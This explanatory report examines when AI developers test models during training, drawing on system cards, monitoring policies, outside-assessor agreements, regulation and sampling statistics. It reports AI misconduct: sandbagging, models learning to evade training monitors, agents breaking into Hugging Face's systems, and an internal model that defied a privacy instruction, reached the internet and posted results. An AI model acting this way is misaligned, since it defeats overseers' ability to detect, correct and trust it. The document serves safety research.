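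A sample of 1,000 transcripts can show that sandbagging was uncommon, but not that it never happened. If it occurred in 0.05% of transcripts, a sample of that size would have a 61% chance of containing no cases.

The newest Anthropic card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. Reviewing it, thezvi found no meaningful difference between its summary of the model's training and those in earlier cards. He also reports that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. He thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the final version's AI research ability to stay below a threshold in its own policy. The difference could also be ordinary variation of the kind Anthropic saw among the Opus 4.6 snapshots. In either case, testing only the final snapshot would have underestimated the AI research ability available to Anthropic's own researchers.

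According to an OpenAI post on how the company measures alignment, the behavior tests in its cards for GPT-6.2 check whether agents get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions, carry out unauthorized requests from other agents, or break the rules in the company's Model Spec. OpenAI uses tests like these to compare one generation of models with the next and to monitor models in use. They show whether GPT-6.2 behaves better than its predecessor, but not when during training a difference arose.

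### OpenAI's checks during training

For changes within a run, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring. According to the same post, it tracks "misalignment flags across training steps" during reinforcement learning. A flag marks possible misbehavior by the model during training. Researchers use the flags to investigate which parts of training cause a problem and to decide "whether to continue, modify, or pause a run". Loss and benchmark scores have long informed decisions about runs in progress, and here the model's behavior does too.

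Changes in the share of flagged episodes during training are harder to interpret than changes in benchmark scores. Suppose the share falls from 0.4% to 0.2% over 1,000 steps. The model may be behaving better, the later tasks may have offered fewer opportunities to cheat, or the model may have become better at avoiding detection. Running the same tasks on both checkpoints would rule out a difference in tasks as the explanation. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehavior and that changes in tasks complicate comparisons between models. It describes the method but gives no flag rates.

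OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced stricter rules after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested behavior in smaller ones. It also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models above a certain capability use tools. Classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes, and automated investigators that use more compute follow up anything suspicious. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers.

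In the same post, OpenAI promises to require stronger evidence of aligned behavior "throughout all of training". Taken literally, that includes pretraining, but the measures it then describes concern reinforcement learning, evaluations and models using tools. There would be little for a monitor of this kind to check during pretraining, because the model is predicting existing text and doesn't act.

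A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, since developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines, summarized in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, cover only reinforcement learning. Under the guidelines, for instance, developers should measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested and set levels at which this would block further progress. They should also use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own test environments, so that they find weaknesses before a model in training does.

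OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments. In the second stage, employees use it for practical work, and in the third, it is available outside the company. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During the research stage, OpenAI evaluates the model's alignment and how easily a monitor can detect unsafe behavior from its reasoning and actions. It relies mostly on isolation at this stage because it can't yet trust alignment alone.

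These reviews control who can use a model. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both belong to the research stage, so a base model could go from one to the other without such a review. The documentation proposed in September might fill that gap if developers had to complete it before starting a run, but the quoted wording refers to continuing one. Pachocki's limit on loss applies more directly to pretraining than OpenAI's other recent proposals, but loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how it behaves.

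### Outside assessors and training checkpoints

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the organizations get some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, "including model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data".

Apollo Research has the broadest task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. Checkpoints are most useful for the question about training, because if the finished model subverts its controls,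 assessors can look for the first checkpoint that does so and examine the training just before it.

thezvi quotes the terms for the other three. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to samples of its checkpoints, training episodes and monitoring records. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's "post-training alignment evaluations". METR's and Transluce's tasks therefore begin after pretraining. "Training" in the terms for Apollo Research and Goodfire could include pretraining, but OpenAI doesn't mention it specifically.

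Outsiders had tested OpenAI's unfinished models before the new agreements. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers had access to snapshots of GPT-4o "at different stages of training and safety mitigation maturity" for several months before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving testers early checkpoints, some with fewer safeguards. The new agreements add internal records, which can show how a behavior developed.

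Even people who want earlier testing usually mean earlier in post-training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has been working towards the proposal in *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, which defines a training run assessment as an analysis of "the post-training pipeline and dynamics" before a release. Assessors would examine intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, and the developer's response to warning signs.

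The agreements have drawn criticism because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, calls the scope very narrow in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

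Apollo Research receives only selected checkpoints, so it could miss a behavior that appeared and disappeared between two of them. METR can set its own priorities within the run OpenAI chose, but its findings won't show whether other runs had the same problems.

The documents cover the following stages. The Olmo 3 report is included for comparison.

| Document | Stage tested | Capability or safety | What the developer or assessor published |
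|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | Mostly the final snapshot; also an early usable snapshot and reinforcement learning | Both | Detailed final results, a summary of the 24-hour review, and rates of some misbehavior during training |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 card | Final snapshot and several earlier ones, probably all from post-training | Both | Final results, and the highest scores on many dangerous capabilities |
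| OpenAI, post on measuring alignment | Reinforcement learning, finished models and internal use | Safety | Methods and examples, without flag rates |
| OpenAI, August post | Reinforcement learning and tool use | Both | Pauses and monitoring rules, without test scores |
| OpenAI, November post | Research, internal use and release | Both | A description of the review process |
| Apollo Research, pilot | Training, evaluations and internal use | Safety | The plan, with two reports to follow |
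| Transluce, pilot | Post-training | Safety | The plan |
| Olmo 3 report, base-model stages | Pretraining and mid-training | Capability | Scores, data and checkpoints |

### Company policies on when to test

The first company policies were more specific about timing than the current ones. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute adjusts for better methods, so if a new technique achieves the same result with half the arithmetic, each operation counts double. The policy also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

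OpenAI set a shorter interval in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. It committed to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted in *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*. In its May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

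Suppose a developer last tested a finished model and is now training one with $R$ times as much effective compute. If the rule requires a test after every $r$-fold increase, the $k$th test is due when the developer has completed this share of the run:

$$f_k = \frac{r^k}{R}$$

For a run with eight times the compute of the previous model, this gives:

| Interval | Tests due |
|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | At 25%, 50% and 100% of the run |
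| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | At 50% |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | At 75% |

In 2023, pretraining used nearly all of the compute, so these points would have fallen during pretraining. Such rules would have led developers to test partly trained base models for dangerous capabilities, but would not have required them to test how the models tended to behave. The results would have been hard to compare across checkpoints because the models had not yet gone through learning-rate decay and fine-tuning.

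Such rules made sense when most progress came from larger pretraining runs. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o, although the two seem to have had much the same base model. A rule that counted only pretraining compute would have missed most of that gain. The update emphasized automated tests that OpenAI can run more often.

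OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the lower one, High, needs sufficient safeguards before release. If "a model under development" reaches the higher one, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI therefore has to test models before they are finished. It did so in August 2026, when it concluded that its unreleased Astra models might have critical cybersecurity capabilities and extended its monitoring to all of their tool use.

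Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, required a full assessment if a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model could meet that condition through a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Version 3, adopted in early 2026, shifted the emphasis to regular Risk Reports on the company's models. According to the Mythos Preview card, if Anthropic releases a "significantly more capable" model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model's "capabilities and propensities affect or change analysis in the Risk Report".

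This duty depends on a release, so a model could pass four times the effective compute of its predecessor in the middle of pretraining without triggering it. The new wording does include propensities, which the tests under the 2023 rule did not. Version 3's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a certain rate of progress. thezvi reports that, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on what it expected from future models.

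Google DeepMind also dropped its numerical interval between evaluations. The September 2025 version of its framework calls for regular evaluations, with alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The company reviews safety cases before releasing a model that has reached such a level, and sometimes before using it internally on a large scale. The framework covers the risk that a model might undermine human control, but the levels it sets for this risk concern only whether a model is able to do so.

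Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, developers compare a model's performance during development with what they expected from similar models and investigate further if it does better. Development stops if the model reaches a critical level of risk that Meta can't reduce. The comparison could lead to a further test during pretraining, but only if the ordinary measurements at that stage showed the model doing better than expected.

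METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of evaluations as an element these policies share, and gives "before deployment, during training, and after deployment" as examples. Readers still have to check what "during training" means in each policy, because a developer could satisfy it by testing a nearly finished assistant a week before release.

### Legal duties in Europe and California

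The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets in advance, this deadline can fall well before training ends. They must also evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks, including risks from development itself.

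The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to run light evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points and must justify their choice. The Code's suggested bases for them include elapsed time, training compute and the stage of development. Signatories must also complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

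A developer could therefore set a trigger halfway through pretraining, but it could also comply by choosing other trigger points and justifying them. The Code treats both a model's capabilities and its propensities as possible sources of risk, so the light tests could cover both. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about training and does not require a test at any particular point in pretraining. It covers models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They also send the state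 summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The law's threshold may also exclude more models than its drafters expected. If the training figures Faisal reports are based on the law's method of counting operations, Anthropic wouldn't have to publish transparency reports for most of the Claude models released in 2026, though it publishes system cards anyway.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to meet requirements like these. It says risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development and after deployment". This wording allows OpenAI to test a pretraining checkpoint but doesn't commit it to doing so.

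### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the most detailed public guidance on early testing. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it describes three kinds of assessment. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests the new model for a particular skill that a would-be attacker lacks and would need to cause serious harm, such as troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. In a threat simulation, people attempt a safe imitation of much of an attack, with and without the model's help.

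A relative assessment can take a few days because most of it is automated, while a bottleneck assessment can take up to a couple of weeks. Threat simulations need so many people and resources that developers may not run one for every model. Only relative assessments are quick enough to repeat throughout a training run. The Forum suggests using them as "leading indicators" to help developers decide whether a model needs a fuller assessment.

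One of these indicators is perplexity on scientific or technical text, which the Forum says can provide information "before traditional benchmarks can be applied". Suppose a developer's last three models each reduced loss on a fixed set of virology papers by 0.02, and a new model's loss is already 0.05 below its predecessor's at a comparable point in training. The developer might then run biology benchmarks on the checkpoint and, if those scores were also unusually high, try a bottleneck assessment. If the concern remained, the developer could tighten security for the rest of the run or restrict access to the model before employees began to use it.

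The loss can't show what the new model could help someone do. The model might have learned the vocabulary of virology papers without being able to solve a laboratory problem. The Forum accepts that nobody can yet reliably infer real-world capabilities from benchmark improvements. It recommends using the data more modestly, to look for breaks in the usual pattern. Unexpectedly low scores also deserve attention, because the test may be faulty or the model may be sandbagging.

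How early to test depends on the risk. A poorly equipped criminal can do little with a model before its release, so developers can leave tests for that kind of misuse until late in development. They need to test earlier for autonomy and deception, because a model could act in unexpected ways inside the company or undermine the tests. The same applies to abilities that would help a sophisticated attacker who stole the weights during training. Developers should also test earlier if they expect a large jump in capability.

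In 2025, some developers had begun to build live displays of leading indicators for continuous monitoring, but the Forum described this as "not currently established practice." Others were trying to fully assess a snapshot close to the release candidate and then use automated tests to check that the candidate hadn't changed too much. The Forum considered those methods unreliable and warned that a model's final capabilities were difficult to predict from early snapshots.

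The guidance also excludes methods for determining whether a model is aligned. A developer following it would test whether a checkpoint can deceive its evaluators, but would need other guidance to test whether the checkpoint tends to deceive them.

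## Why safety assessment of checkpoints is less common

Developers rarely explain why they measure a base model's abilities throughout pretraining but leave most tests of its behavior until later. Yet in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), a group that included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing for both dangerous capabilities and harmful tendencies at regular intervals during a training run. A year later, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models "as appropriate, before and during training" (Belfield, 2025, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*), though the words "as appropriate" leave the timing to each company.

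Researchers and outside evaluators have documented several obstacles to safety testing, but mostly for models that are nearly finished. The same obstacles may explain the lack of safety tests during pretraining, but this is an inference, and it is more convincing for some obstacles than for others.

### Base models and finished assistants

A base model has no settled way of treating a user, so a developer may reasonably doubt that its behavior predicts much about the assistant's. Tice and colleagues, for example, ranked two base models by misaligned choices, and post-training reversed the order. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also reports that safety changed between Olmo 3's training stages, but the versions it compares differ in both their data and their training objectives, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

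Some effects do last, however. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes Qwen3 base models that were given an extra stage of safety training before post-training. They were immediately safer than the originals. After fine-tuning on general data with no safety examples, harmful requests still succeeded less often against them than against any comparison model, and they remained safer through reinforcement learning. But these models differed because researchers had deliberately given them different data. A small difference between neighboring checkpoints might not last.

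A base model's results can also be useful even if they don't predict the assistant's. Shevlane and colleagues warn that tests at the end of a long development process will probably reveal little about the base model, especially after safety fine-tuning. Someone who steals the base model can skip that fine-tuning. Early results would also help determine whether training suppresses evidence of worse misalignment, a question raised in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. If a tendency appears in an early checkpoint and then disappears, the developer at least knows what to look for in later checkpoints.

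A partly trained model is not yet an assistant, which is a good reason not to treat an early behavior score as a forecast of how the assistant will behave. But this doesn't justify skipping tests of hazardous knowledge or memorized private text, which don't depend on how the model treats users.

### Scores without an agreed response

Few developers will run a test whose result wouldn't change what they do. If a mathematics score stalls, they can add mathematics data or wait for mid-training. If the share of misaligned choices rises from 30% to 40% halfway through pretraining, they have no agreed threshold for deciding whether to change the data, let alone whether to pause training and leave a very expensive computing cluster idle. They may also expect post-training to solve the problem.

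The closest published support for this explanation comes from Apollo Research, which argues in *We need 3rd party training run assessments* that developers investigate training mainly to fix problems with capability and usability, and perhaps misbehavior that is easy to see. Apollo's impression is that alignment work during development is already "very rushed and resource-constrained". If a model looks fine in use, product teams have little reason to search for a hidden tendency. Apollo is writing about post-training, where safety scores can at least influence the next round of fine-tuning. The incentive to search is probably weaker during pretraining, but that is an inference.

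Shevlane and colleagues suggested responses to a worrying result. The developer could study why the problem arose, change the data or the training method, or train a smaller model than planned. They recommended delaying or pausing the run if the result was bad enough. To make pausing easier, they said, developers should have other projects ready to use the idle chips and avoid firm promises about release dates. The later experiments on pretraining data make changing the data a more realistic response than it was in 2023.

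Developers still lack rules for what to do in response to particular scores. They can't set these rules without knowing how ordinary runs score, which they can learn only by running the tests. A developer could start by collecting scores for a run or two without acting on them.

Shevlane and colleagues point out that developers who repeatedly reject models that fail a test may end up selecting training methods that produce models good at passing it. Developers would reduce this risk by setting aside some tests whose results they don't use in any decision about the training run.

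### Harm before release

One argument for leaving safety tests until shortly before people use a model is that car makers crash-test finished cars before selling them, not half-built ones. The argument seems even stronger for a pretraining checkpoint, which has no users or tools and only predicts existing text.

METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that AI models are unlike ordinary products because they can cause harm before release. An attacker could steal a model's weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals while the company trains it or uses it internally. METR adds that a company can withdraw a model from service, but stopping a training run doesn't remove the risk that someone will steal the existing weights.

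Theft is the threat most relevant to pretraining. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a thief who obtains a version without safeguards bypasses every protection in the released product. A base model has no such safeguards. Someone who stole one near the end of pretraining would avoid most of the expensive work and could fine-tune it for any purpose. To judge how much security the weights need, a developer has to know what the checkpoint could do after fine-tuning, because its behavior beforehand matters much less to a thief.

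Early internal use is a better documented danger. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will first operate within the companies that develop them. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, OpenAI temporarily withdrew an unreleased model in 2026 after several incidents. In one, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such cases to a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board.

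METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they couldn't have made one that was hard to shut down.

All of these agents had been through post-training, so the incidents are a reason to test before internal use rather than halfway through pretraining. METR asks for tests of dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use "at a minimum". In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues recommend a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If internal use begins soon after pretraining ends, a developer who has already tried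 the tests on checkpoints will be better prepared.

### The cost of measuring rare behavior

Outside experts often don't get enough time even with a finished model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. At 20 days each, ten checkpoints would take a single team 200 business days.

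Automated tests are much faster, but they need many samples to detect rare behavior. As in the formula for pass@k, the chance of seeing no bad outputs in $n$ independent samples is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the rate of bad outputs. To rule out a rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, the tester needs

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A clean result on 300 samples therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean samples. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) is the source for the exact sample sizes in the second column of the table below. The other columns multiply those sizes for a developer who wants the same limit for each of 20 scenarios.

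| Upper limit on the rate | Samples per scenario | 20 scenarios, one checkpoint | 20 scenarios, ten checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 59,800 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 | 599,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 599,120 | 5,991,200 |

Generating six million samples takes little computation compared with pretraining if the answers are short. At 500 tokens each, they come to 3 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on one, so the whole set would take as much as training on 1 billion tokens, or less than 0.02% of the main training stage of the smaller Olmo 3 model. Generation uses the chips less efficiently, so the real share would be higher, though still modest. For agent tasks at 100,000 tokens per attempt, however, the same number of samples would take over 3% of the run's arithmetic.

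Grading is harder to scale. At one minute per answer, a person would need 1,000 hours to grade the 60,000 samples in the first row and 100,000 hours for the 6 million in the last. An automated grader is faster, but if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless answers, it would produce about 6,000 false alarms in the last row. If 0.01% of answers were harmful, that row would contain only about 600 real cases.

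These sample sizes also assume that the samples are independent. Suppose 300 samples consist of 12 groups of 25 similar prompts, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Under the standard correction that Kaur uses, they provide about as much information as 88 independent samples, so a test with no failures would only bound the failure rate at roughly 3.4%. Even with independent samples, the result would apply only to prompts like the ones in the test.

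There are several ways to reduce the cost. If a developer needs only the average rate over ten checkpoints, 300 clean samples from each one together limit that average to 0.1%. Some newer methods avoid waiting for a rare failure to happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability $p$ that each prompt in a small set produces a harmful output. They convert it to a score,

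$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and fit a line to the ten highest scores to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, they were within a factor of ten for 86% of their misuse forecasts. Their experiments included the base versions of two Claude models, so the method doesn't require a finished assistant. A factor of ten is a wide margin, though, and the forecasts can change with the choice of prompts.

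Another method makes the failure more common on purpose. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model $M$ and a copy $N$ fine-tuned to avoid the failure. They then reverse and exaggerate the effect of the fine-tuning on each next token $u$:

$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\,[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)] - \log Z_\alpha$$

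Here $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a single token decides whether the model fails, and $M$ chooses the bad token 1% of the time while $N$ chooses it 0.1% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$ the failure rate rises to about 9%, and with $\alpha = 2$ to about 51%. The researchers measure the rate at values of $\alpha$ where failures are common and extrapolate back to the original models. With up to about 1,000 labeled samples, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000, a task that might otherwise take hundreds of thousands of samples. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. A developer could in principle apply this to a pretraining checkpoint by fine-tuning a copy of it, but would have to check that the extrapolation still works.

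Apollo Research points out in its proposal that tests of the final model delay its release, while tests of checkpoints can run alongside training. The work and expense involved are a convincing explanation for the lack of expert trials and of precise estimates for very rare behavior, but they don't explain why developers would skip a few hundred short samples per scenario.

### What capability scores can and can't screen for

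General capability scores give some indication of how dangerous a model is. A model that can't write a working program is unlikely to find flaws in software, so its developer may see no need for a separate cybersecurity test yet. Shevlane and colleagues expect that dangerous capabilities will often correlate with general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked general capability and training compute. More capable models showed greater weaponization risk on its measure, as one would expect if hazardous knowledge grows along with other knowledge.

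Even if general ability and hazardous knowledge are strongly correlated, a model can have more hazardous knowledge than its general ability would suggest. If the correlation were 0.9 and both followed a bell curve, about 1% of models with exactly average ability would have hazardous knowledge more than one standard deviation above average. With a correlation of 0.7, 8% would. Such exceptions are most likely when the training data is unusual. Belfield wants companies to report how much biological sequence data they plan to use, partly because this data may give a model biological abilities that a general score wouldn't predict.

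Using general capability scores to rule out danger also fails if the scores understate the model's capability, as they often do before learning-rate decay and fine-tuning. Developers who rely on this method should therefore use the highest scores that reasonable prompting and further training can produce.

Capability tests don't measure propensity, which is what a model tends to do with its abilities. Two models may be equally good at finding a flaw in a program, and so get the same score on a test of finding flaws, even if one reports the flaw and the other exploits it. *Safetywashing* found that more capable models scored higher on truthfulness but were also more sycophantic, while bias scores had a fairly weak relation to capability. A correlation across models also may not hold within one training run, since Amber's score on TruthfulQA fell as its pretraining progressed.

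Capability scores are therefore a reasonable way to decide when to start testing for a dangerous ability, provided the training data is ordinary and the scores aren't artificially low, but they can't replace even a crude test of behavior.

### Competition and secrecy

Competitors could learn from an unfinished model's test results how capable it will be and when to expect it. Shevlane and colleagues worry that rivals would then rush their own releases and spend less time on safety. Belfield lists training dates, planned compute and expected capability as information that companies may consider commercially sensitive. These are good reasons not to publish results, but a company can still test in private.

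Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know how much private testing takes place. Companies in METR's 2026 assessment could withdraw without anyone announcing it and could redact non-public information about themselves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central to its conclusions. In *total research transparency would be nice*, an evaluator complains that evaluators must justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards already in place, possibly because they had little access to earlier versions.

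Competition could also reduce the testing itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators have to rush because AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He thinks only a legal requirement would change this.

The concerns about secrecy are manageable. Financial auditors, for example, already work with information of similar value. Belfield argues that companies could give general information to the public and details to their governments, and that this would take little extra work because they already have the information. Apollo Research proposes a simple arrangement in which an outside evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the outputs. The evaluator never sees the training data or methods. The main remaining risk is that a large collection of outputs could help a competitor imitate the model.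 The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the analysis on its own computers.

Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers exchange alignment results more freely than capability results, because alignment results reveal less about future products. If secrecy were the main obstacle, tests of behavior should be easier to publish than tests of capability. The open training runs are stronger evidence that secrecy is not the main obstacle. Ai2 released Olmo 3's data, methods and checkpoints, so it had little left to protect, yet its published tests of the base-model stages still concern capability. Habit, cost and the lack of an agreed response are more plausible explanations for Olmo 3.

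### A modest assessment of a checkpoint

There is no standard safety assessment for pretraining checkpoints, but existing methods are enough for a small one. A developer might run it early in the main stage, halfway through that stage, at its end, and again after mid-training. The thresholds below are suggestions based on the available evidence, and no developer has adopted them as rules.

| Part | What the developer runs | Finding that would justify action | First response |
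|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Answer ranking on hazardous questions and on ordinary science questions | The hazardous score rises clearly faster than the ordinary one at two neighboring checkpoints | Fine-tune a copy, run a fuller expert test and review the security of the weights |
| Private text | The openings of 1,000 sensitive passages | The model recites a passage that must stay private | Remove remaining copies of it from the data |
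| Harmful completions | 300 harmful openings and 300 harmless ones | Harmful continuations increase while the quality of the harmless ones stays the same | Look for a cause in recent data |
| Choices as an AI | 300 two-option situations in three wordings | Misaligned choices increase in every wording and remain more common after brief, identical fine-tuning | Try a different data mix on a short branch |

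The last three parts need about 2,500 short outputs per checkpoint, or 10,000 in total. The fine-tuned copies would probably cost more than the outputs.

Such a small assessment can detect only large changes. If a model gives misaligned responses in near 40% of 300 situations, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a change of less than 8 points could easily be due to chance. Using the same situations every time and retesting at a neighboring checkpoint would help distinguish real changes from chance.

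A clean result means little unless the test can detect a bad model. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here could be a copy of the checkpoint that the developer has trained to behave badly. A procedure that flags nearly every model is also useless, because it can't separate unsafe models from acceptable ones. If a procedure flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If unsafe models instead fail on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence.

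Most findings would justify further investigation or a change in the training data. Pausing the run would make sense if a fine-tuned copy showed a dangerous ability and the company's security couldn't protect the weights from theft, because further training could only make them more valuable to a thief. A bad score on a test of choices between two described actions would not justify a pause by itself, since the model may behave quite differently when it has tools and a real task. Kaur recommends setting the decision criteria before the results come in. For a checkpoint, that means before the run starts, when a strict threshold wouldn't yet disrupt anyone's schedule.
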